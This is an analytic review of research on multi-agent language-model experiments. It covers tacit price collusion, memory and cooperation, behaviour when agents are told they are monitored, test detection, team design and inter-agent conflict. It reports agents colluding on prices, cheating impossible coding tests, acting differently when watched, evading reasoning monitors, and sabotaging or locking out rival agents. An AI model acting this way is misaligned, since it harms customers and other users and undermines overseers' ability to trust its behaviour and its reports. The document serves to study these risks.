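Anthropic gave language-model agents a similar pricing problem. Three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

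Theory helps explain why removing the communication channel might not be enough. Talking helps sellers agree on a price, but seeing each other's prices lets them detect undercutting. Anthropic removed the channel but still let the sellers see each other's prices.

But matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs should also charge the same price, though a lower one. Anthropic describes the agents' behaviour as collusion but doesn't give the prices they charged without the channel. It also doesn't report a version with the board hidden, which would show whether high prices depended on the agents seeing it.

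*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, set prices for 300 rounds. Each unit cost the agents $1. The competitive price was $1.47, and a price of about $1.93 would have maximised their joint profit. The agents started near the competitive price but averaged $1.67, which earned them 44% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion.

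The experimenters then added random noise of 15%, 35% or 50% to each seller's demand. The share of extra profit stayed between 45% and 48%, well within the margin of error of the original result. The prompt showed each agent its competitor's exact price after every round, so the agent could check whether a bad month was due to cheating. The result is therefore compatible with Green and Porter, whose firms fight price wars when demand is weak. It shows that these agents tolerate noisy sales, but not that they can collude without seeing each other's prices.

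Good visibility isn't always enough, either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could communicate played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. The condition derived above concerns an agent that defects while its partner cooperates, but copies of one model may all switch to defecting together, leaving no cooperator to protect.

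### Longer memories

An agent needs a record of what happened to punish or forgive. Lengthening that record changes the agent's capability, because it remembers more, and also lets agents see more of one another's past actions. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of record length by varying the number of past rounds in a language model's prompt from none to 80.

Two or three copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. The agents were told in the prompt that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and that they should maximise their long-run payoffs. The experiment covered seven open models, with three runs of each setting. The table shows average cooperation rates for some of the models when they reasoned before choosing.

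| Game and model | No visible rounds | 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 99% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: GPT-OSS-120B | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods game: GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 73% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Public goods game: Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust game: Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 100% | 47% | 46% | 7% |
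| Trust game: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5% | 100% | 92% | 99% | 98% |

Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed above 90% whenever agents could see at least two rounds. When GPT-OSS-20B answered without reasoning, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also fell, from 99% with one visible round to 25% with 80, while the six other models stayed at 100% with 80.

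A model's result in one game did not reliably predict its result in another. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma once it could see the last round, but almost never contributed to the public goods game when it could see a long history. Llama-3.3-70B was unaffected by history in the public goods game but stopped cooperating in the trust game. The declines also varied in size. The 18 declines include Mistral-7B's in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 38% with two visible rounds to 35% with 80.

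The cooperation rate can also be a poor guide to collective welfare. In the trust game, the pair earns 20 points in total whenever the second player cooperates and 8 whenever it defects, regardless of what the first player does. With 80 visible rounds, Mistral-7B cooperated in only 35% of its choices but averaged 7.96 points per player, out of a possible 10.

### What theory predicts about memory

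In theory, the first round of memory should matter most. Without any record, agents can't respond to a defection, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. With one round of memory, agents can sustain cooperation by cooperating if both did so in the previous round and defecting otherwise. A single defection then leads both agents to defect in every later round. With Liu and colleagues' payoffs, an agent that defects gains 100 points once and then loses 100 in each later round, and the agents should expect about 99 later rounds.

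A longer record can't destroy this equilibrium, because the agents can ignore everything before the last round. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium with any length of record, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two a pair of agents will reach. A decline in cooperation is therefore consistent with the theory, but the theory doesn't predict it.

The prediction about the first round held for some models. When Gemma-3-12B reasoned before choosing, its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 3% with no history to 100% with one round. But Mistral-7B already cooperated 82% of the time with no history. When the models answered without reasoning, all seven cooperated at least 87% of the time with no history. The threat of punishment can't explain cooperation between agents that have no memory. These models may be following a habit from training, and there is little reason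 to expect that habit to persist when the prompt fills up with other information.

Liu and colleagues suggest that long records make it harder to recover from mistakes. The record of past actions was accurate, so there were no false alarms of the kind described earlier. But language models choose partly at random, and an occasional defection can provoke retaliation. With a two-round window, these defections soon drop out of the prompt, but with an 80-round window they stay and may encourage more.

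A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose two agents trust each other only when every visible round is free of defections, and each cooperates at random in 90% of rounds. A two-round record would be free of defections 66% of the time, but an 80-round record would be free of them only about once in 21 million. Real models don't follow such a strict rule, but the example shows how agents that forget old defections can keep cooperating as if they had forgiven them. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which long memories also reduced cooperation among people.

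Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the record's length from that of its contents by keeping 80 rounds in the trust-game prompt but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so a long prompt alone doesn't explain the decline. This doesn't show that the models were reasoning badly, because a sensible agent would also be more willing to trust a partner after 78 rounds of apparent cooperation.

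Groups that mix memory lengths give more direct evidence that a long memory makes agents less forgiving. When an agent that could see two past rounds played the trust game with one that could see 80, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout-17B. In the three-player public goods game, a single agent with a long memory also lowered the group's welfare. A developer who extends the memory of only some agents may therefore harm the others.

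Reasoning often made the decline worse, but not always. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game without reasoning and 7% with it. By contrast, Gemma-3-12B contributed 0% of the time in the public goods game without reasoning and 53% with it. Both results come from three runs, and outcomes in long-memory games sometimes varied widely between runs.

### Can training make agents more forgiving?

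Liu and colleagues found that models that kept cooperating used more language about the future in their reasoning. To test whether this mattered, they trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. The rate also rose in the three games outside the training, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, and from 17% to 96% in a game where players gain by slightly undercutting each other's claims.

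The experimenters chose the training examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate regardless of its reasons. Games between copies of the trained model can't show whether it did, because two agents that always cooperate would score as well as two that reason about the future.

If the partner were replaced by one that always defects, an agent that cooperates because it values the future should stop helping, while an agent that cooperates unconditionally would keep losing. A better test would pair the trained model with scripted partners, some that defect once by mistake and others that defect constantly, and vary the length of the record separately. A usefully forgiving agent would cooperate again with the first group and protect itself from the second.

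## When agents are told they are being watched

An agent may know that others will see its choices, be told that an overseer is monitoring it, or infer from its surroundings that it is being tested. Each of these can change its behaviour even if the task and its payoffs stay the same.

An agent whose choices are public may cooperate to build a reputation with future partners. A monitoring notice may make an agent expect a penalty or remind it what the person who wrote the prompt wants. An agent that suspects a test may behave well to pass, or behave badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

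Suppose two agents play one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Defecting therefore gains an agent 1 or 2 points. Each agent also believes that an overseer who catches it defecting will impose a 10-point penalty. If an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is half a point and it defects. If a notice that it is being watched raises its estimate to 40%, the expected penalty is 4 points and it cooperates. Collective welfare is then 6 with the notice and 2 without it, whether or not the overseer exists, so a tester who always includes the notice will not observe the lower figure.

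### Public and private choices

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether language models cooperate more when other agents will see their choices. They used five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, of which three were reasoning models and two were ordinary instruction-following models. The models played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Each round was against a stranger with a public score from −5 to +5 and a short record of past choices.

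In half of the 1,000 trials, the prompt stated that future opponents would see the model's choice, and that cooperating would add 1 to its score and defecting would subtract 1. In the other half, the prompt stated that the choice was anonymous and would leave no record. No further rounds followed, so a good reputation never benefited the model.

Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often in public than in private, and instruction-following models 3.9 points more often. Jung and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences. If each type of model played 1,000 trials in total, the margin would be about 6 points, so the smaller difference could be due to chance. The stranger's reputation had a much larger effect. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-following models 37 points more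 often.

The public prompt also shows the model which choice other people approve of, because it gives a point for cooperation and takes one away for defection. A cleaner comparison would explain the same scoring rule in both versions and change only whether anyone will see the result.

### Sellers under government monitoring

In its pricing experiment with two copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also tested the effect of telling agents they were being monitored. Some prompts told the agent that the government was monitoring its behaviour, its thoughts or both, to make sure it wasn't colluding with competitors. The table shows the sellers' extra profit as a share of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, averaged over 20 runs.

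| Instructions | No notice | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 44% | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| Maximise profit, with advice that cooperating often pays | 32% | 37% | 62% | 32% |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 61% | 60% | 53% | 59% |

When sellers were instructed simply to maximise profit, their share fell by 16 percentage points when they were also told that the government was monitoring behaviour. The margin of error is about 22 points, so the notice may have had no effect. Sellers explicitly instructed to collude hardly responded to any of the notices.

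When the prompt advised cooperation, announcing that the government was monitoring the agents' thoughts raised the share from 32% to 62%, the largest change in the nine comparisons. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even as the largest of nine. But the share was again 32% when the notice mentioned both thoughts and behaviour, which is hard to explain if announcing thought monitoring really encourages collusion.

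The wording of the notices may explain some of these results. Each notice mentions collusion, so it could suggest the idea to an agent as well as discourage it. When the prompt told this small model to avoid collusion, its average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90 and the sellers' profits fell, so both customers and sellers were worse off. GPT-5.4 charged the competitive price of $1.47 when it received the same instruction. The small model's response to a monitoring notice may therefore be a poor predictor of how larger models would respond.

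Reading the agents' reasoning would not have revealed the increase in collusion. A language model that judged the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 36% both with and without the notice about thoughts. Actual fines made little difference. When another agent could fine the sellers, they still earned 39% of the extra profit, although that agent had been instructed to keep the fines small.

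### Debates in front of an observer

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among groups of four GPT-5.2 agents, 20 for each of five descriptions of who was observing. Each group debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. The experiment measured the agents' wording, not their decisions. The main measure was the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and how much this ratio rose from the first round to the last.

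| What the prompt said | Rise in variety of words | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
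| Researchers are your audience, but nobody is monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

After correction for the number of comparisons, the variety of words differed significantly only between agents monitored by university researchers and those with an unmonitored audience. That difference was large compared with the normal variation between debates (1.05 standard deviations). Monitored and unmonitored agents did not differ significantly. Neither did agents with human and AI observers, although Covas and Hidalgo Toledo interpret that comparison as evidence that human evaluation has a stronger effect. Agents with an audience wrote significantly longer messages than all the others, but only by about 3%.

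Repeating four of the conditions gave almost identical results. In three of them, the original and repeat averages matched to a tenth of a percentage point. Separate sets of 20 debates with this much variation would normally differ by a point or two, so the match is too close to be reassuring.

Even a reliable effect on vocabulary would not show that observation changes what a group does. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found that agents in every condition discussed the same philosophical positions at a similar level, but organised their arguments differently. To test whether observation affects cooperation, an experimenter would have to give the agents a joint decision to make and record what they decide under each description of the observation.

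### The observer or the wording

The clearest evidence about wording comes from an experiment with single agents. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so the model could pass only by cheating. He then repeated the tasks with one extra sentence in the prompt.

| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
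|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will check the transcript for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases to pass the tests | 1 |

Every version used the same tasks, so the results can be compared task by task. With the recording notice, the agent stopped cheating on 16 tasks and started cheating on none. The agent passed 28 or 29 of the 30 solvable tasks in every version, so the notices didn't noticeably harm honest work.

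The most effective sentence doesn't mention an observer, so the monitoring notices may have worked partly by reminding the agent of a rule rather than by making it expect to be caught. But the recording notice doesn't state a rule and still reduced cheating by almost three quarters. Ghosh concludes that the data can't separate the two explanations.

The debates have a similar problem. The notice about university researchers told the agents that the researchers would evaluate their "ethical alignment" and how they represented their own nature. In a debate about AI consciousness, this could affect the agents' wording by signaling to them which parts of the topic matter.

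### Can models tell a test from real use?

A model can suspect that it is being tested even if nobody mentions an observer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise a test. The researchers, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model several questions about where a transcript came from.

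They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest release tested scored highest. All of these models have since had successors, which may score higher.

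The scores depend partly on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Models also tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use, whichever model did the rating. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in these ratings, so a benchmark with a different mix of conversations could rank the models differently.

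A model that can recognise a test when asked also won't necessarily think about it unprompted or act on it. Some evaluators look for models that mention unprompted that they might be in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a report by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

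Other searches found far fewer remarks about being tested. In Ghosh's experiments, only 1 of 570 transcripts without a monitoring notice mentioned that the task looked like a test, but the developer's interface hid the models' private reasoning. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a search of 1,680 agent runs for words such as "evaluator" and "simulation". Most matches were ordinary descriptions of the task, and the clear cases came mainly from one Gemini model. In the clear cases, the agent usually refused or behaved safely, though in one it noticed the test and misbehaved anyway. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so such searches give only a lower limit on how often models do.

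None of these reports measures test awareness in a group of interacting agents, where one agent's suspicion could spread. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of noticing that it is in a test, and any agent that notices tells the rest. If they notice independently, the whole group will know in 65% of runs. Copies of one model would probably notice in many of the same runs, which would bring the figure closer to 10%. We can't tell from single-agent measurements where a real group would fall between these two figures.

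### Estimating behaviour that nobody observes

Suppose a group behaves well in a share m of its test runs, and believes that someone is watching in a share t of them. We want to know u, how often it behaves well when it believes nobody is watching. At best, every run in which it feels watched goes well. These runs account for t of the total, so the other m − t good runs must come from the remaining 1 − t. Therefore

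u ≥ (m − t) / (1 − t)

If the group behaves well in 95% of all runs (m) and feels watched in half of them (t), it behaves well in at least 90% of the runs where it feels unwatched (u). With the same m, if t is 90%, u could be as low as 50%. If t is 95% or more, u could be zero, so the test can't rule out a group that always misbehaves when it feels unwatched. More runs of the same test won't help, because they make the estimate of m more precise without changing t.

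An AUROC score can't be used as an estimate of t, because it measures how well a model ranks transcripts when asked, not how often the model infers that it is being watched. But t is probably high in many game experiments, because a prompt that lists the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and instructs the model to choose C or D doesn't look much like ordinary work.

A tester can learn more by giving the same groups the same tasks and changing only what they are told about observation. In Ghosh's experiment, the agent cheated on 37% of the impossible tasks without a notice and on 10% with the recording notice. A developer who tested only with the notice and then removed it would underestimate cheating on these tasks by a factor of almost four. If the product keeps the notice, 10% is the better estimate, at least until the agents learn whether anyone acts on the recordings.

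The comparison needs more than a "watched" and an "unwatched" version. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that telling people they are unobserved gives them information they can reasonably doubt. An agent might likewise treat such a statement as part of a test. A tester could therefore add one version that doesn't mention observation and another that states the relevant rule without naming an observer. If the rule alone has the same effect as the monitoring notice, the tester has no evidence that the observer matters.

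When testing groups of agents, the tester should assign each of these versions to whole groups, so the experiment needs many groups. If each group either cooperates or doesn't, the tester needs about 200 groups per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 90% to 80%. The debate experiment had 20 groups per version.

Researchers can also try to change an agent's belief about whether it is being watched without changing the prompt. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with test awareness shifted models' behaviour in safety tests. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial models.

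Another approach, used by OpenAI researchers, is to take a real conversation, remove the model's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. This keeps the setting mostly genuine, although Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected judgements of whether a conversation was real, even after the new model had rewritten several messages. The method is harder to apply to a group, because once a new agent sends a different message, the other agents' recorded replies no longer fit and the tester has to rerun the whole group from that point.

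## Teams of working agents when the model beneath them is replaced

A developer who builds a team of language-model agents decides how many agents to use, what each one does, which of them exchange messages and who checks the results. The developer tunes these choices to one model and often keeps them when a newer model replaces it. The new team may well outperform the old one, but a design that made up for the old model's weaknesses can limit the new model, and the new agents can also work together differently.

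### When one agent would do better alone

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four designs of team on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without checking them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets agents message each other directly. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less computing to use.

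The table shows the success rate of single agents, averaged over the models, and how much the best and worst team designs changed it. The changes are relative, so +80.8% is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
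| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

Financial analysis suits a team because separate agents can study news, company filings and business operations at the same time. In the *Minecraft* task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item. Teams split these steps among several agents and spent much of their budget on messages.

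Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. An invented example shows why such a threshold might exist. Suppose a second agent completes 20% of the tasks the first would fail, but coordination problems make the pair fail 25% of the tasks the first would complete. If a single agent succeeds 30% of the time, the pair succeeds 36.5% of the time. If a new model then raises the single agent's rate to 60%, the pair's rate rises to 53%. Testing the pair before and after the change would show an improvement, but the developer would have to test one agent alone to find out that it now does better than the pair.

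The break-even point in this example is 44%, but it would move if the new model were also better at coordinating. If the second agent corrected 50% of failures and coordination turned only 10% of successes into failures, the pair would succeed 74% of the time and would still be worth having. Kim and colleagues' statistical model is poorly suited to detecting such an improvement because it gives each team design one fixed value for properties such as message overhead, whichever model the agents use.

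### How firm the threshold is

Leaving aside a small term for overlapping work, the effect of adding agents in that statistical model is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect falls to zero at b = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. But the 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient is exactly right, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

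The evidence that a threshold exists is weaker than the paper suggests. The 260 experimental settings come from only six benchmarks, and the coefficient of −0.236 is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for this. Kim and colleagues still call the threshold their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's success rate remains significant. But that coefficient is positive, which means only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better, and it doesn't test whether extra agents stop helping.

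The software and command-line benchmarks provide better support, since the threshold held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each success rate comes from only 20 tasks, so its margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The table also contains exceptions to the threshold. A decentralised team did better than single agents in the office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. In the command-line tasks, a centralised team did worse than single agents, which succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

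Kim and colleagues also report that teams perform worse on tasks with many tools. The fitted coefficient seems to imply the opposite, that the more efficient designs, including the single agent, do relatively worse as the number of tools grows. On the office tasks, which had the most tools of any benchmark (16), decentralised teams did best.

The statistical model is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting how well that design will perform. It picked the best design for 87% of the settings that Kim and colleagues held out when fitting it, compared with 20% for guessing. Those settings came from the same six benchmarks, so a developer with a new kind of task can't count on the same accuracy.

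### Team size and partial upgrades

The best number of agents can also change with the model. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams did best with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained less and less from adding agents beyond five. A developer who kept seven agents after this upgrade could have paid for agents that no longer helped.

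Large teams use up a fixed budget quickly. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of reasoning turns that a team of n agents needs as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent used 7.2 turns on average. The formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, although it was derived from much smaller teams. Kim and colleagues infer that each agent's share of the budget becomes too small beyond three or four agents. That inference is hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.0 Flash performing best with a team of seven.

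*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a different number for teams that build web applications, where each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. A team that uses few tokens per agent can still build an application that doesn't work.

A developer might also upgrade only some of the roles. Kim and colleagues tested this on the web-search benchmark by mixing strong and weak models from the same company. In centralised teams from all three companies, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, this arrangement also beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%, though a gap this size could be due to chance if each figure comes from 100 tasks. Across 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model, while the decentralised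 ones averaged 2 points above.

### A stronger model that obeyed a bad instruction

Replacing the model can change how a team handles faults, even if the team performs better without faults. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three existing systems and ran each on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles that share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge sends wrong answers back for correction. Camel pairs two agents that shop on a simulated website. Without faults, GPT-5 outperformed DeepSeek-V3 by 10 percentage points in MetaGPT, 9 in Table-Critic and 5 in Camel.

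The robustness score is the share of tasks the system still solves with a fault, out of those it solves without one. The table shows four of the results.

| System and fault | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, false information in an agent's output | 45.3% | 23.3% |
| MetaGPT, a plan that can't work | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| Table-Critic, an agent with a confused role | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| Table-Critic, a judge told to trust every answer | 6.3% | 70.6% |

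GPT-5 coped better with false information in MetaGPT because it compared what it received with the original task and recovered correct information from the shared messages. The trust instruction reversed this advantage in Table-Critic, where the experimenters told the judge to accept every answer without checking, then put errors into the reasoning behind the answers. The GPT-5 judge obeyed and almost never sent an answer back. The DeepSeek-V3 judge often ignored the instruction and questioned suspicious answers, so its team usually recovered. The fault reduced the share of all tasks solved from 87% to about 5.5% for the GPT-5 team, and from 78% to about 55% for the DeepSeek-V3 team.

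Table-Critic's recovery with DeepSeek-V3 depended on both its correction loop and a judge that disobeyed its instruction. A developer who tested the system only with that model might have credited the loop alone. Disobedience wasn't enough by itself, since the same kind of instruction left MetaGPT and Camel with a score of zero, apparently with both models.

Jia and colleagues attribute the reversal to GPT-5's stricter obedience, and the judges' recorded behaviour supports this. But the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that each new model from one company will be more vulnerable than the last. It is also debatable whether GPT-5 made a mistake. Its judge had an explicit instruction from whoever configured the system, and a judge that readily ignored legitimate instructions would cause other problems. Jia and colleagues suggest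 that agents should pause or report a problem when an instruction conflicts with the evidence.

The scores come from single runs, which matters most for Camel. Without faults, it solved only about a third of its tasks, and some of those might have failed on a second fault-free run. Comparing the systems is also difficult. With faulty plans, Table-Critic scored over 89%, while MetaGPT scored as little as 44%. Jia and colleagues credit the correction loop for Table-Critic's higher score, but the two systems also did different kinds of work.

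### Swarms that share a codebase

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments are closer to a real upgrade because they compare several generations of its own models. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and the generations differ in training as well as ability.

Anthropic began with a task in which the agents didn't depend on one another. It asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and gave them a forum to coordinate and review each other's findings. The Mythos Preview swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate Mythos Preview agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the swarm's findings came from code outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within the assigned areas, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token, so the swarm's higher total doesn't show a large benefit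 from teamwork.

With Opus 4.8, the swarm found only 41 flaws. We can't tell how much of the difference from Mythos Preview came from better coordination, because agents that were individually better at searching would also find more flaws.

Agents depend on one another much more when they build a single program. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a forum and a shared code repository, and measured the fraction of their proposed changes that were merged into the main program. Swarms of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but left most of them unmerged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Swarms using newer models merged most of their changes.

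A second measure, code sharing, shows how the newer models managed this. An agent's sharing score for a file is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. Its overall score is the average across files, with more weight given to files where the agent wrote a larger share. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another has sharing scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and an overall score of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored very low because their agents mostly worked in their own files, so few of their changes could conflict. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and relatively high sharing.

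A developer who tracked only merged changes would have concluded that Opus 4.8 had learned to collaborate. Dividing up the files is a reasonable way to avoid conflicts, and human programmers do it too, but it works less well when one change requires edits to many parts of a program.

The experiment can't show which approach produces better software, because every swarm's game was bad. The games ran at the wrong speed for people, and their controls were hard to understand. Assigning roles to the agents, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference. A good result on either measure of teamwork is therefore weak evidence that the team did useful work.

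### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of a model in similar situations tend to make similar choices. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game task at the same time, 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic told a swarm to build something impressive, with each agent making its own project. More than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have messaged each other to divide up the possibilities.

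Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of making a certain mistake, and the system fails if at least three of them make it. If the mistakes are independent, the system fails about 1.2% of the time. If all ten agents always make the same choice, it fails 5% of the time. Testing one agent would not reveal this difference, because its error rate is 5% in both cases.

Anthropic saw a more severe failure when agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

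A test with one agent could easily miss this problem. Suppose a queue can handle 100 requests a second and each agent sends 30. Three agents send 90 and cause no trouble, but ten send 300 and overload it. Anthropic attributes the flood of requests to agents behaving alike, but a group of different models might also overload the queue, because each agent gains by sending requests more often than the others. A forum could let the agents agree on limits, as Anthropic suggests, but they would need a reason to keep to them.

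### Scattered facts and a lying source

An experiment in which no agent had all the facts shows most clearly how a model's ability alone differs from its ability in a group. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that only individual agents knew favoured the better one.

For example, suppose four agents all know four strengths of candidate A and two of candidate B, and each agent also knows one further strength of B that the others don't. Each agent counts four strengths for A and three for B, so agents who vote on what they individually know will always choose A. If they pool their facts, they count four for A and six for B.

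Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions per model. Groups of Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%. The weaker groups therefore lost at least 60 percentage points through discussion. Testing single agents would have shown almost no difference between the models.

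With 400 discussions per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is far too large to be chance. But the vote alone doesn't show whether agents failed to mention their facts or the other agents gave those facts too little weight. A tester could distinguish these two failures by adding a scripted agent that always states what it knows.

Groups also need to reject false information. In another experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions. Newer models generally did better. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

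Anthropic points out that agents need opposite habits to do well in the two experiments. An agent that trusts others more will more readily accept a lone colleague's surprising fact, but also more readily believe a liar. Making agents generally more trusting or more suspicious would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, which suggests it was better at judging when to trust.

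This ability may not protect a team from the fault that Jia and colleagues injected, because nobody told the agent in Anthropic's experiment to trust the scouts. A model might notice every contradiction and still accept false reports if instructed to. A developer who upgrades a team's judge would need to test it with and without such an instruction.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents discover that they are working against each other. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At most one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

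All the models tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and in many runs the conflict escalated. Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. In some, one agent won by shutting the others out. In others, all but one gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the conflict was still unresolved at the end.

While 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. Anthropic suggests that agents running on the two older models failed to consider that the other agents might simply have different instructions. Agents that recognised this often apologised, undid the damage and asked a person to decide.

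The final outcome does not reflect the lockouts that came before some of the Mythos truces. A developer whose system stopped working during a lockout would count this as a failure, even if the agents later reached a truce. A record of the damage done before each truce would show whether Mythos 5 avoided conflict or only resolved it after it began.

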